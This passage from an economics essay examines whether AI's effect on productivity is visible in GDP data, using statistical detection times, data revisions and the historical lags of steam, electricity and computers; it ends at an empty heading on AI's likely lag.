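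In a rough reconstruction, the result depends heavily on which year's prices are used. The AI sector was about 0.35 per cent of GDP in 2024. Valued at 2024 prices, a 28-fold increase in its output would add about 9 per cent to GDP. Valued at 2025 prices, after AI had become much cheaper, the same increase would add only 0.8 per cent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors and gives an increase of about 5 per cent. Roughly half a point of this would appear without any quality adjustment, so the adjustment adds about 4.5 points, close to the published figure.

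Korinek and McKelvey call their figures an upper bound because quality gains in an intermediate input don't raise final output one for one. Suppose a law firm uses a model that is 16 times better for the money, but its clients receive the same contracts as before. Adjusting for quality raises both the AI company's real output and the amount of AI the law firm uses up. The two changes cancel out, so GDP stays the same. If the firm does produce more or better contracts, GDP should already include at least part of the gain.

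Test scores are also an uncertain guide to economic value. People often use powerful models for simple tasks, and a model that solves harder mathematics problems isn't worth more to someone who uses it to tidy emails. Korinek and McKelvey accept all this, and they don't claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough yet to change the headline figures materially.

The correction matters more for AI that consumers buy directly. Suppose they spend $30 billion a year on it, about 0.1 per cent of GDP, and its true price halves each year while the official index stays flat. Measured growth would then be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points a year.

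### The slowdown after 2004

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. US output per hour grew by about 3¼ per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, then by about 1½ per cent a year. If growth had continued at the earlier rate, business output in 2015 would have been 24 per cent, or about $3 trillion, larger. Smartphones and social media spread during the slowdown, and some people suspected that the statistics missed their benefits.

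Missed benefits can explain the slowdown after 2004 only if the errors grew, because the statistics had missed some benefits before then too. Byrne and colleagues checked this by recalculating growth with better price indices and a broader measure of investment. They found that errors in computer prices had grown, but by then the United States was making far fewer computers. In *Does Growing Mismeasurement Explain Disappointing Growth?*, Byrne and Reinsdorf (2017) estimate that the correction for computers and communications equipment adds almost 0.3 points a year to productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only about 0.1 points afterwards. The corrections together made the slowdown slightly larger.

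They also looked for something like a J-curve. Spending on training, reorganisation and brand-building grew faster than output in 1995–2004, and counting it adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in that period. After 2004 it grew only as fast as output, so the data showed no surge of hidden investment that could explain the slowdown. Productivity growth also slowed in retail and manufacturing, where the statistics are relatively good.

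The value of free services was too small to account for the missing output. The American Economic Association's summary of Syverson's work gives estimates based on the time people spend online, ranging from $100 billion in 2012 to almost $1 trillion in 2015. The higher figure covers the internet as a whole, and even $1 trillion is about a third of the missing output. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those where information technology was more important.

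### How much growth could be missing now

The same test applies to AI. Suppose output per hour has grown 2 percentage points a year faster than the official figures show since ChatGPT appeared. After three and a half years, the statistics would be missing about 7 per cent of GDP, or $2.4 trillion a year. That is more than nine times the AI sector's value added in 2025, on Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, and more than twice the highest of those estimates for the internet. People often get more from a product than they pay for it, but much of that extra benefit has never counted as GDP for any product. An error this large is very unlikely, and an acceleration on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would be even harder to miss.

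Smaller errors are quite plausible and could matter for the current dispute. Misclassified servers might take 0.2 points off measured annual growth, uncounted reorganisation another 0.2, and uncounted improvements in consumer services 0.1. The first figure comes from Goldman Sachs's estimate and the other two are little more than guesses, but together they would exceed most estimates of AI's current contribution to productivity growth. Other errors, such as unrecorded working hours, have the opposite effect.

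Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be harder to measure than the internet was. Better computers and free websites helped people do things, so their effect on the economy was limited by how much people could do with them. AI might remove that limit by replacing people's labour altogether. But they also expect replacing labour to make AI's effect easier to see in GDP. If a company can sell AI as a substitute for an employee, the price it can charge depends on the employee's wage and not just on the price of last year's model. AI prices might then stop falling so fast, and revenue would grow as AI became more capable, possibly quite suddenly.

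## How many years of data it takes to see a change in growth

Growth varies so much from year to year that a change in its trend would take time to see, even if GDP counted everything it should. The lack of a clear signal is evidence against an effect from AI of a given size only if we could have detected it in the data by now.

### The calculation

Suppose growth in each year differs from a constant trend by a random amount, and let s, the standard deviation, be the typical size of those differences. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so an average over n years typically misses the trend by only s/√n, which is its standard error. By convention, a difference of two standard errors is enough to treat a change as more than chance. If the trend rises by d, the new average should reach that threshold when

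d = 2s/√n, which gives n = (2s/d)²

If s is 1.5 percentage points, it takes 9 years of data to detect a 1-point rise in growth, 36 years to detect a half-point rise, and one year to detect a 3-point rise.

US growth in output per hour has varied more than that. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a 2006 New York Fed article, puts the standard deviation of annualised quarterly growth at nearly 4 percentage points. Growth was above 5 per cent or below zero in 43 per cent of quarters after 1947. If quarters are independent of each other, averaging four of them halves the standard deviation, so s is about 2 points.

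| Rise in trend growth (points) | Years to detect, s = 1.5 | Years to detect, s = 2 | Years for a reliable test, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 64 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 25 | 49 |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 31 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The last column shows about twice as many years because the basic formula gives only an even chance of detecting a real rise in growth. To detect it four times out of five, the rise has to equal 2.8 standard errors instead of 2, which multiplies the years needed by (2.8/2)², or nearly 2.

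US growth has picked up by 0.8 percentage points since late 2019, a change that would take 25 years of data to detect. AI's contribution, which Furman estimates at about 0.14 points a year, would take more than 800 years.

Even these times are too short, because they assume that we know the old trend exactly. The usual baseline is 2007–19, and average growth over those 12 years has its own standard error of 2/√12 = 0.58 points. Two standard errors of the difference between the old and new averages can therefore never fall below about 1.2 points, however many new years of data we collect. Even with s at 1.5, the limit is 0.9 points, so a comparison with 2007–19 alone could never establish a rise of 0.8 points. A longer baseline would be more precise, but it would include earlier periods of fast growth, and growth has hardly picked up compared with the average since 1947.

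Booms and slumps often last more than a year, so consecutive years of data provide less information than independent ones would. If the correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.2, and falls geometrically over longer gaps, the number of years needed rises by 50% for every entry in the table.

Rebounds make a change in growth quicker to detect. If output per hour always returned to a fixed path after a shock, errors would cancel out instead of accumulating, and detection would take 2s/d years instead of (2s/d)² years. A rise of 0.8 points would then take 5 years to detect instead of 25. Some of the productivity jump of 2020 reversed, but there is little reason to think that every shock does.

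### What the data since ChatGPT can rule out

US output per hour has grown by about 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, according to Philip Luck's figures for CSIS. ChatGPT was released almost four years ago, so if s is 2, the standard error of that average is about 1 point. The table compares that rate with the rates that different rises in growth would have produced, starting from the 2007–19 average of 1.5 per cent.

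| Rise in trend since late 2022 (points) | Expected growth (% a year) | Gap from 2.4%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

The data are strong evidence against a rise of 5 points and fairly good evidence against 3. They fit a rise of 1 point slightly better than no rise, but the difference is far too small to tell which is right.

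This test also assumes that the trend jumped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. If it rose only a year ago, there is one year of data, with a standard error of 2 points. Output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent in that year, so a recent rise of 3 points in the trend would be only about one standard error away from the data. Predictions of 10 per cent growth by now were wrong, but there is little evidence yet against a gradual rise.

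### Did anyone notice the Industrial Revolution?

British trend growth also rose by only about 0.8 percentage points in 1822, and British output was much less steady. Crafts and Mills found that the variance of annual growth was 35 to 250 times that of trend growth, so its standard deviation was 6 to 16 times as large. In their model of GDP per person, the typical unpredictable movement in one year was 5.5 per cent, which equals about 20 years of growth at the 1707–1822 trend rate.

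When Crafts and Mills let the trend change gradually, the estimated trend in GDP per person was never two standard errors above zero, even in the late nineteenth century. Taken literally, this result means that six centuries of data couldn't establish that incomes were growing. Crafts and Mills thought this conclusion was wrong. In the straight-line model they preferred, output returns to its trend, so deviations from it cancel out and detection is much faster.

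That advantage depends partly on hindsight. When Crafts and Mills tested the whole period after 1663 without allowing for later changes in trend, shocks to income looked permanent. The shocks looked temporary only when the model included the breaks of 1707 and 1822. Someone living in 1830 would have needed to know that the trend had just changed to use the method that shows the change most clearly.

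Historians disagree about how much the leading economists of the time noticed. An article on the economics site VoxEU argues that the best-informed contemporaries were unaware of what the changes around them implied, and "firmly dismissed the possibility" of such a transformation. They had good reason to dismiss it, because almost all useful materials then came from plants or animals, so land limited what an economy could produce (Wrigley 2003).

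*The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* puts more weight on what Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo did see. Growth was central to their work, and because they lived just before or during the Industrial Revolution, they "could hardly help but be impressed" by the changes. Both accounts can be right, since people can be impressed by new industries and still expect growth to end.

They also had very little change in average income to notice. Smith died in 1790, Ricardo in 1823 and Malthus in 1834, so only Malthus lived more than about a year after the 1822 break. None of them had GDP statistics. Their failure to foresee sustained growth is therefore weak evidence that experts overlook large accelerations in the data.

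### How economists came to accept the acceleration of 1995

Economists in the 1990s had quarterly statistics, but they still took about five years to agree that US productivity growth had risen. In 1996 Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan argued that gains from information technology were real but not yet visible in the data. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) traces what forecasters could see at each date. In February 1997 the official figures showed productivity growth of only 1.0 per cent a year over the previous five years. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for Congress, expected 1.2 per cent a year over the next ten.

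By 1999 the press was celebrating a "new economy". The economist Robert Gordon (1999) published the best-known objection, *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?* He accepted that growth in output per hour had risen from 1.13 per cent a year in 1972–95 to 2.15 per cent since late 1995, but argued that three things explained the whole rise.

Part of the increase in productivity growth came from improved price indices, which raised measured growth by 0.43 points compared with the earlier period. Another part came from the boom, since productivity normally rises in one. The rest came from factories making computers, whose official price was falling by 37 per cent a year. Outside durable manufacturing, productivity growth had risen by about 0.7 points, and the improved indices and the boom were enough to account for that. Gordon concluded that there had been no underlying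 acceleration in the 99 per cent of the economy that didn't make computers.

His objection was reasonable at the time, because with just over three years of data and s at 2, the standard error was 1.1 points, slightly more than the entire rise. More data from the boom couldn't have refuted it, because he expected productivity to grow fast in a boom.

The 2001 recession was a better test of whether the gains were cyclical, because cyclical gains should have vanished when the economy shrank. Productivity growth stayed fairly strong. Kahn and Rich write that economists generally accepted only then that faster growth was likely to last. Kevin Stiroh also found that the gains had spread to industries that bought information technology. A recession could test the current pickup in the same way, and would probably be more informative than several more good years.

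By the time economists agreed that growth had sped up, more than half of the fast period had passed. In January 2001 the CBO raised its ten-year projection to 2.7 per cent a year, but growth roughly halved after 2004. Economists were also slow to recognise this slowdown. In 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues projected growth of about 2.5 per cent a year for the next decade and saw little evidence of a return to the low rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Growth then stayed close to those low rates until the end of 2019.

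These mistakes can lead to bad policy. Many economists think that policymakers in the 1970s kept interest rates too low because they hadn't noticed that productivity growth had slowed, and that this contributed to double-digit inflation. Luck warns of a similar danger for the budget. In February 2026 the CBO included an allowance for AI in its productivity projection for the first time, so projected tax revenue now depends partly on gains that may not happen.

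### The past keeps changing

Some of the delay in the 1990s came from revisions to the data. In early 1997, forecasters had only the first official estimate of productivity growth in 1996, which was 0.8 per cent. A year later the estimate was 1.9 per cent, after a new survey had cut estimated growth in hours and other data had raised output. By 2007 it was 2.7 per cent.

Revisions can also change estimates of average growth over a whole period. FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares estimates for 1989–95. The estimate was 0.89 per cent a year in September 1996 and 1.40 per cent by February 2000, partly because statisticians had started to count software as investment. It is now 1.51 per cent. The total increase of 0.6 percentage points is three quarters as large as the current US pickup. Greenspan was right that the figures he had were too low, but raising the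 estimate of growth before 1995 makes the later acceleration smaller.

In a recent and ordinary revision, the BLS raised its estimate of growth in output per hour for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent after a month, because more complete data had added 1.2 points to output growth and taken 0.1 off growth in hours. Since these rates are annualised, the revision raised the level of output per hour by only about 0.3 per cent, which adds roughly 0.05 points to average annual growth since late 2019. The same release revised manufacturing productivity from a rise of 0.3 per cent to a fall of 0.5 per cent.

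This year's growth figure of 4.9 per cent may change again. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* discussed growth at the same rate in the third quarter of 2025 and asked whether it was a lasting shift or "another blip". The BLS now describes this year's figure as the highest since 2020, so it must have lowered the 2025 figure.

Revisions to a single quarter matter little for judging the trend, but those that move several years in the same direction matter much more, and collecting more data doesn't average them out. In September 2024, the annual update of the national accounts raised productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, about a quarter of the current pickup.

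### Models that estimate the chance of a new trend

Kahn and Rich built a model to detect changes sooner. It assumes that trend growth is always at one of two rates, which they estimated at 1.3 and 2.9 per cent a year, and calculates the probability that it is at the higher one.

A simplified version that uses only productivity data shows how slowly such probabilities can move. If average growth is g and s is 2 points, each year of data multiplies the odds in favour of the high state by

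exp[(2.9 − 1.3) × (g − 2.1) ÷ 2²]

where 2.1 is the midpoint between the two states. Starting from even odds, growth of 2.9 per cent takes about 9 years to bring them to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. Growth of 2.3 per cent, the US average since late 2019, takes 37 years, because it is so close to the midpoint.

Kahn and Rich's full model adds hourly pay and consumer spending per hour worked. Over long periods these grow at about the same rate as productivity, but much of their short-term variation is unrelated, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to be real. A fourth series, total hours worked, helps separate the business cycle. In their more technical paper, Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify changes in the trend.

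Kahn and Rich ran their model on the data available in each year of the 1990s. It gave a preliminary sign of faster growth within a year of the change, which they date to 1997, and a clear sign within two years. Economists took much longer to detect the change, but Kahn and Rich designed the model afterward, when they already knew that growth had sped up.

The model's next test went less smoothly. In 2005 weak pay growth raised its probability of a return to slow growth. The BLS then revised pay upwards, the probability fell below 5 per cent, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". The model now dates the slowdown to 2005, so the original signal was correct and the revision temporarily hid it.

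Data revisions have also changed the model's estimates for the current pickup. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reports that in August 2024 the model still indicated slow growth, despite strong headline figures. By November, after the national accounts were updated, it put the chance of being in the high-growth state at 41 per cent. The update had raised growth in pay and consumption even more than growth in productivity.

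A separate model at the San Francisco Fed gave a 57 per cent chance that the economy was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 when it used labour productivity, but only 21 per cent when it used total factor productivity. The bank's economists find this encouraging because the same model, with data only up to 1997, would have shown a similar pattern just before the best years of the boom. But that is only one precedent, and the Cleveland Fed lists several occasions when early signs of a change were not followed by one.

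Both models are designed to detect a return to a kind of growth the United States has had before. In Kahn and Rich's model, productivity grows about 3 per cent a year in the high-growth state, so even a 100 per cent probability of being in that state would mean only that productivity was growing about as fast as in 1995–2004.

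## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity growth

A new technology's effect on growth may be missing from the figures because the data are noisy or because it hasn't happened yet. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all spread for decades before productivity growth clearly rose. The usual estimates of this lag are about 80 years for steam, counting from James Watt's patent of 1769; 40 for electricity, from Thomas Edison's first power station of 1882; and 20 for computers, from the microprocessors of the 1970s. Other start dates are just as reasonable and give very different lags.

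### How much steam added to British growth

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, made the first long-run estimate of what steam contributed to British growth. He counted two kinds of gain. Firms gave each worker more steam power, which is capital deepening, and each unit of power became cheaper to supply, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

steam's contribution = steam capital's share of income × growth in steam capital per worker + cost savings as a percentage of GDP ÷ years in the period

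Between 1870 and 1910, steam engines in mines and factories added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Capital deepening contributed 0.09 points. Income from the engines was 2.2 per cent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year (0.022 × 3.9 = 0.09). The rest came from cheaper steam power. The yearly cost of one horsepower, in 1900 prices, fell from £7.9 to £4.0, which saved users about £38 million a year on the 9.66 million horsepower they had by the end of the period. That saving was 1.84 per cent of GDP, or 0.05 points a year over 40 years.

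The estimated saving is probably somewhat too high, because firms would have used less power if it had still cost £7.9. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives all three in percentage points a year.

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
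| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth for 60 years after Watt's patent. Most of the later rise in its contribution came from railways. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and investors built the network so quickly that by 1855 its capital was worth 30 per cent of a year's GDP. Steam engines in mines and factories made their largest contribution after 1870, a century after the patent.

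Some economic historians would count only the cost savings because, as Robert Fogel argued, without railways investors would have put their money into something else and earned the normal return. Counting this way reduces steam's contribution from 0.20 to 0.04 percentage points in 1830–50 and from 0.41 to 0.21 in 1850–70, which is still the peak.

The estimates also leave out any benefits that other industries got from steam without paying for them. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial cities. The benefits were probably greater after 1850, when newer engines ran more steadily and suited larger factories. Including them would increase steam's estimated effect but would not make it start earlier.

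### Why steam took so long

Water power competed strongly with steam. The table shows how much power each supplied in Britain, and the yearly cost of a steam horsepower in the money of the time. The first cost is for a mining engine of the kind used before Watt's. The others are for a textile mill where coal was cheap, and the last is for 1910.

| | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
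| Steam (horsepower) | 5,000 | 35,000 | 165,000 | 2,060,000 | 9,659,000 |
| Water (horsepower) | 70,000 | 120,000 | 165,000 | 230,000 | 178,000 |
| Yearly cost of a steam horsepower | £33.5 | £20.4 | £20.4 | £8.0 | £4.0 |

In 1830 steam supplied no more power than water did, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital. Like cotton, steam was so small a part of the economy that even rapid growth barely affected the national figures.

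Watt's engines used steam at low pressure and burned 12.5 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines needed 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Cornish tin mines used high pressure decades before most mills did, because coal was very expensive in Cornwall. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power above all, so high-pressure engines weren't worth the money there until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

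Steam took even longer to spread in shipping, because ships carry their own fuel and the fuel for a long voyage left little room for cargo. Around 1870 steamships could make money on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could sail profitably from Britain to California.

Other machines have also spread from the few users they suited at first to everyone else. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) gives the example of tractors, which farmers in the American Wheat Belt adopted in the 1920s. Tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt because early models could do only a few kinds of work. Part of the lag before a technology raises productivity growth is therefore the time it takes to make the technology good enough for most of its uses. Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked within about 30 years if we count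 from the boiler of the 1840s.

### Electricity and the layout of factories

Electric motors were useful within a few years of Edison's first power station, but factories had been laid out for steam. One engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop the entire factory. Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

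Manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883, at first putting them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. During the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, so they could stop one group and leave the others running. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so saving a quarter of it lowered total costs by at most 0.75 per cent.

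The big gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes, which the drive shafts had blocked. Buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer had to hold up the shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker said manufacturers often found that electric power raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were early, enthusiastic users, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

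The next table shows the share of power for driving US factory machines that was electric. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives these shares and the productivity index from which the growth rates are calculated.

| Decade | Electric share of power at end of decade (%) | Growth in manufacturing output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1879–89 | under 1 | 2.4 |
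| 1889–99 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 1899–1909 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 1909–19 | 53 | 1.1 |
| 1919–29 | 78 | 5.6 |

By 1919 electricity supplied more than half of factory power, yet productivity growth had slowed slightly. Productivity growth then increased about fivefold. Electricity's share of power rose about as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s, so how factories used electricity must have mattered more than how many had it.

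The economic historian Paul David is known for explaining why electricity took so long to raise productivity and for comparing that delay with the slow gains from computers. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) restates his argument. Owners had little reason to scrap a factory that still worked, and adding an electric motor to an old building brought few of the benefits of electricity. Many waited until they needed a new plant, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in one.

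Separate motors also spread slowly for other reasons. They required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914, as large power stations replaced factories' own generators. Factories bought the electricity for 36 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer recommended driving machines in groups for many purposes.

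### Was electricity the cause of the 1920s surge?

TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in 1919–29, after about three decades at less than 1 per cent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright take this as a sign of a common cause, and electricity was reaching all of these industries. But the economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), thinks that because the gains were so widespread, they may owe more to America's tolerance of "creative destruction" than to any particular technology.

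The breadth of the gains fits both explanations, since a business climate that lets old firms fail would also affect many industries. But the differences between industries favour electricity, although the evidence is only a correlation. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, and the relationship grew stronger during the 1920s.

David and Wright attribute only part of the rise in productivity growth to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully, and fewer workers left. More recruits had been to high school, which suited factories where workers had to keep learning new routines. Assembly lines also spread in the 1920s. Some depended on electric motors, but cheap power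 alone wouldn't have produced them.

Britain shows how much these other conditions mattered. TFP growth in its manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37, and capital became more productive in every group of industries, as expected from electrification. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but their productivity growth had risen by 1.3 percentage points, compared with more than 4 in the United States. Britain also had a more difficult decade, with an overvalued currency and lost export markets, so workers' schooling and how firms treated them can't explain the whole gap.

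### Solow's paradox

Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). American companies spent billions on computers, but growth in output per hour fell from 3.4 per cent a year in 1948–73 to 1.2 per cent in 1979–97 (Issues in Science and Technology, *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*). Oliner and Sichel (1994) recall in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* that analysts studying the 1980s couldn't find much of a contribution to growth from computing equipment.

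One common explanation for Solow's paradox was that computers still made up a fairly small part of GDP and of the capital stock. Triplett (1998) lists it first among the common explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. In 1979 computing equipment provided less than 2 per cent of the services that firms got from all their equipment. By 1992 it provided about 18 per cent.

Later estimates made the paradox look smaller. The table below shows the sources of growth in US output per hour, in percentage points a year. The figures are from Oliner and Sichel's *Information Technology and Productivity* (2002), as Crafts presents them. "Computing" includes software and communications equipment.

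| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing capital per hour | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| TFP growth in making computing equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total from computing | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

On these figures, computing already accounted for half of US productivity growth when Solow made his remark. The effect was hard to see because growth from other sources had fallen so far. To bring growth of 1.2 per cent back to 3.4, computers would have had to add another 2.2 percentage points, more than they added even in the late 1990s.

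This doesn't entirely answer Solow, because growth accounting assumes that computers earned a normal return. In 1974–90 computing capital received 3.3 per cent of income and grew by about 12 per cent a year per hour worked, which gives the contribution of 0.41 points. If firms had wasted half of what they spent on computers, the calculated contribution would still be 0.41 points, and the waste would appear as lower TFP growth elsewhere. The figures can't establish whether computers were worth what firms paid for them, so they show only that computers could have had a large effect in the 1980s.

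David and Wright suggest that early computers may have disappointed their buyers partly because the industry had concentrated on general-purpose machines and software. Much of what it sold wasn't closely matched to its intended users' tasks, so firms had to adapt it themselves.

### The acceleration of 1995 and how it ended

Between 1991–95 and 1996–2001, growth in US output per hour rose by 0.89 percentage points. Computing's contribution rose by 0.92 points, so it accounts for the whole acceleration. About 0.36 points of that came from faster productivity growth in making computing equipment. This made the equipment cheaper, so firms bought more of it, which added the other 0.56 points.

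These accounts show little sign of the kind of gain that came from rebuilding factories in the 1920s. If firms had become much more efficient by reorganising around their computers, TFP growth outside the computing industry should have risen, but it fell from 0.61 to 0.47 points. Kevin Stiroh found that industries which bought more information technology also sped up. This suggests that users did benefit, but extra equipment could explain much of that. The accounts also don't remove the effect of the late-1990s boom.

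Productivity growth roughly halved after 2004. In this method, equipment's contribution to growth is the growth rate of equipment per hour multiplied by its share of income, so the boost can end even though everyone keeps using the equipment. In 1996–2001 computing capital per hour grew by about 16 per cent a year and earned 6.3 per cent of income, which added 1.02 points to growth. If it had grown by 8 per cent a year, it would have added 0.5 points. By the time of the slowdown, the United States was also making far fewer of its own computers, so it gained less from productivity growth in that industry.

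The boost from computers therefore lasted about ten years, half as long as the lag people usually cite for it. Electricity's strongest effect was also short. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.7 per cent a year in 1889–1909 to 5.3 per cent in the 1920s, then fell to about 2 per cent in 1929–37, during the Depression. Steam's contribution was much smaller but stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points for 80 years.

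### How the start date changes the lag

Crafts gives lags of about 80 years for steam, counted from Watt's engine, and 40 for electricity, counted from the first commercial power stations. For computers, the lag was a little over 20 years, counted from the first microprocessors to 1995, when productivity growth accelerated. The table shows the lags from other start dates. The date of the dynamo, the electric generator, comes from Bet On It's *Computers, Growth, and Google*.

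| Technology | Start date | Visible effect | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | First Newcomen engine, 1712 | about 1850 | 138 |
| | Watt's patent, 1769 | about 1850 | 81 |
| | Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830 | about 1850 | 20 |
| Electricity | Siemens's dynamo, 1866 | about 1920 | 54 |
| | Edison's power station, 1882 | about 1920 | 38 |
| | Alternating-current motors go on sale, 1892 | about 1920 | 28 |
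| Computers | First commercial computers, 1951 | 1995 | 44 |
| | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1995 | 24 |
| | IBM personal computer, 1981 | 1995 | 14 |

The figures of 80, 40 and 20 years for steam, electricity and computers use different kinds of start date. Mines had used an earlier steam engine for more than half a century before Watt improved it. Edison's power station was among the first of its kind, while the microprocessor arrived 20 years after companies began buying computers. Counting all three from first commercial use gives about 140, 40 and 45 years, so computers took at least as long as electricity.

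The end dates are also inconsistent. Steam's date marks the start of its largest contribution, electricity's marks a surge in manufacturing, and computing's marks an acceleration across the whole business sector. If a technology's effect counts as visible once it adds 0.2 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, steam took about 60 years from Watt's patent. Computing had passed that level by 1974–90, when it added 0.68 points a year, more than steam ever did.

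Some of that difference arises because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which they couldn't do for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raised each half of computing's contribution by a little under 0.1 points. Without the adjustment, the total for 1974–90 would still be about 0.5. He therefore thought computers had affected productivity quite quickly, and that the real paradox might be why people had expected so much of them.

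### Are the lags getting shorter?

Three cases are too few to show that the lags are getting shorter. Even if the lags had nothing to do with the dates of the inventions, three different numbers would fall in descending order one time in six. The cases also come from two countries, and the first country to adopt a technology may take longest to benefit from it. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories caught up with American ones within a decade because its engineers could copy what had worked elsewhere.

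There are better reasons to expect shorter lags than the sequence itself. According to the University of Sussex summary *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts argued that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies because they have stronger science, spend more on research and have more developed capital markets. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) makes a similar point and calls the speed and size of the gains from computing historically unprecedented. But each technology also required people to reorganise work, which more research spending does little to speed up. Steam moved people into factories, electricity changed production lines and computers changed offices.

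The history of electricity would have been a poor guide to when computers would raise productivity growth. David and Wright calculated that the American economy in the late 1980s was about as computerised as its factories had been electrified at the start of the twentieth century. The surge in productivity growth from electricity came some 20 years after that point, so on the same timetable the surge from computers would have begun around 2008. Instead it began in 1995 and had ended by about 2005. David and Wright had warned against using the comparison to predict timing, because the two technologies could produce similar statistics for different reasons. They concluded from the history of electricity only that it was too early to be disappointed in computers.

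Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson have since made that argument about AI, saying that optimism about a technology and disappointing productivity figures can both be justified while an economy is restructuring. Steam, electricity and computers are good examples of this, but economists study them because they eventually raised productivity growth. A technology that never did so would have looked the same in its early decades. The three lags therefore give some idea of how long a large effect can take to arrive, but not of how likely one is.

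### Why steam cannot explain the take-off

Steam also never added enough to growth to have caused the take-off. It added 0.02 percentage points a year in 1800–30, when British output per hour grew by 0.29 per cent a year. Trend growth in income per person rose by 0.76 points in 1822. Steam's contribution was equal to about a quarter of that rise in the two decades after 1830, and only about half even at its peak.

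Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention". Kishtainy describes this as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. Such a method would explain why growth lasted, since it produced new technologies as the gains from older ones faded. This explanation is hard to test because nobody has measured the method separately from the growth it is supposed to explain.

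If Crafts is right, steam's 80-year lag isn't the best guide to how long another Industrial Revolution would take. Better methods of invention raise the growth rate itself, and a small rise can take decades to become noticeable. Crafts thinks AI could be another such improvement if it makes research more productive.

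## How long the lag might be for AI

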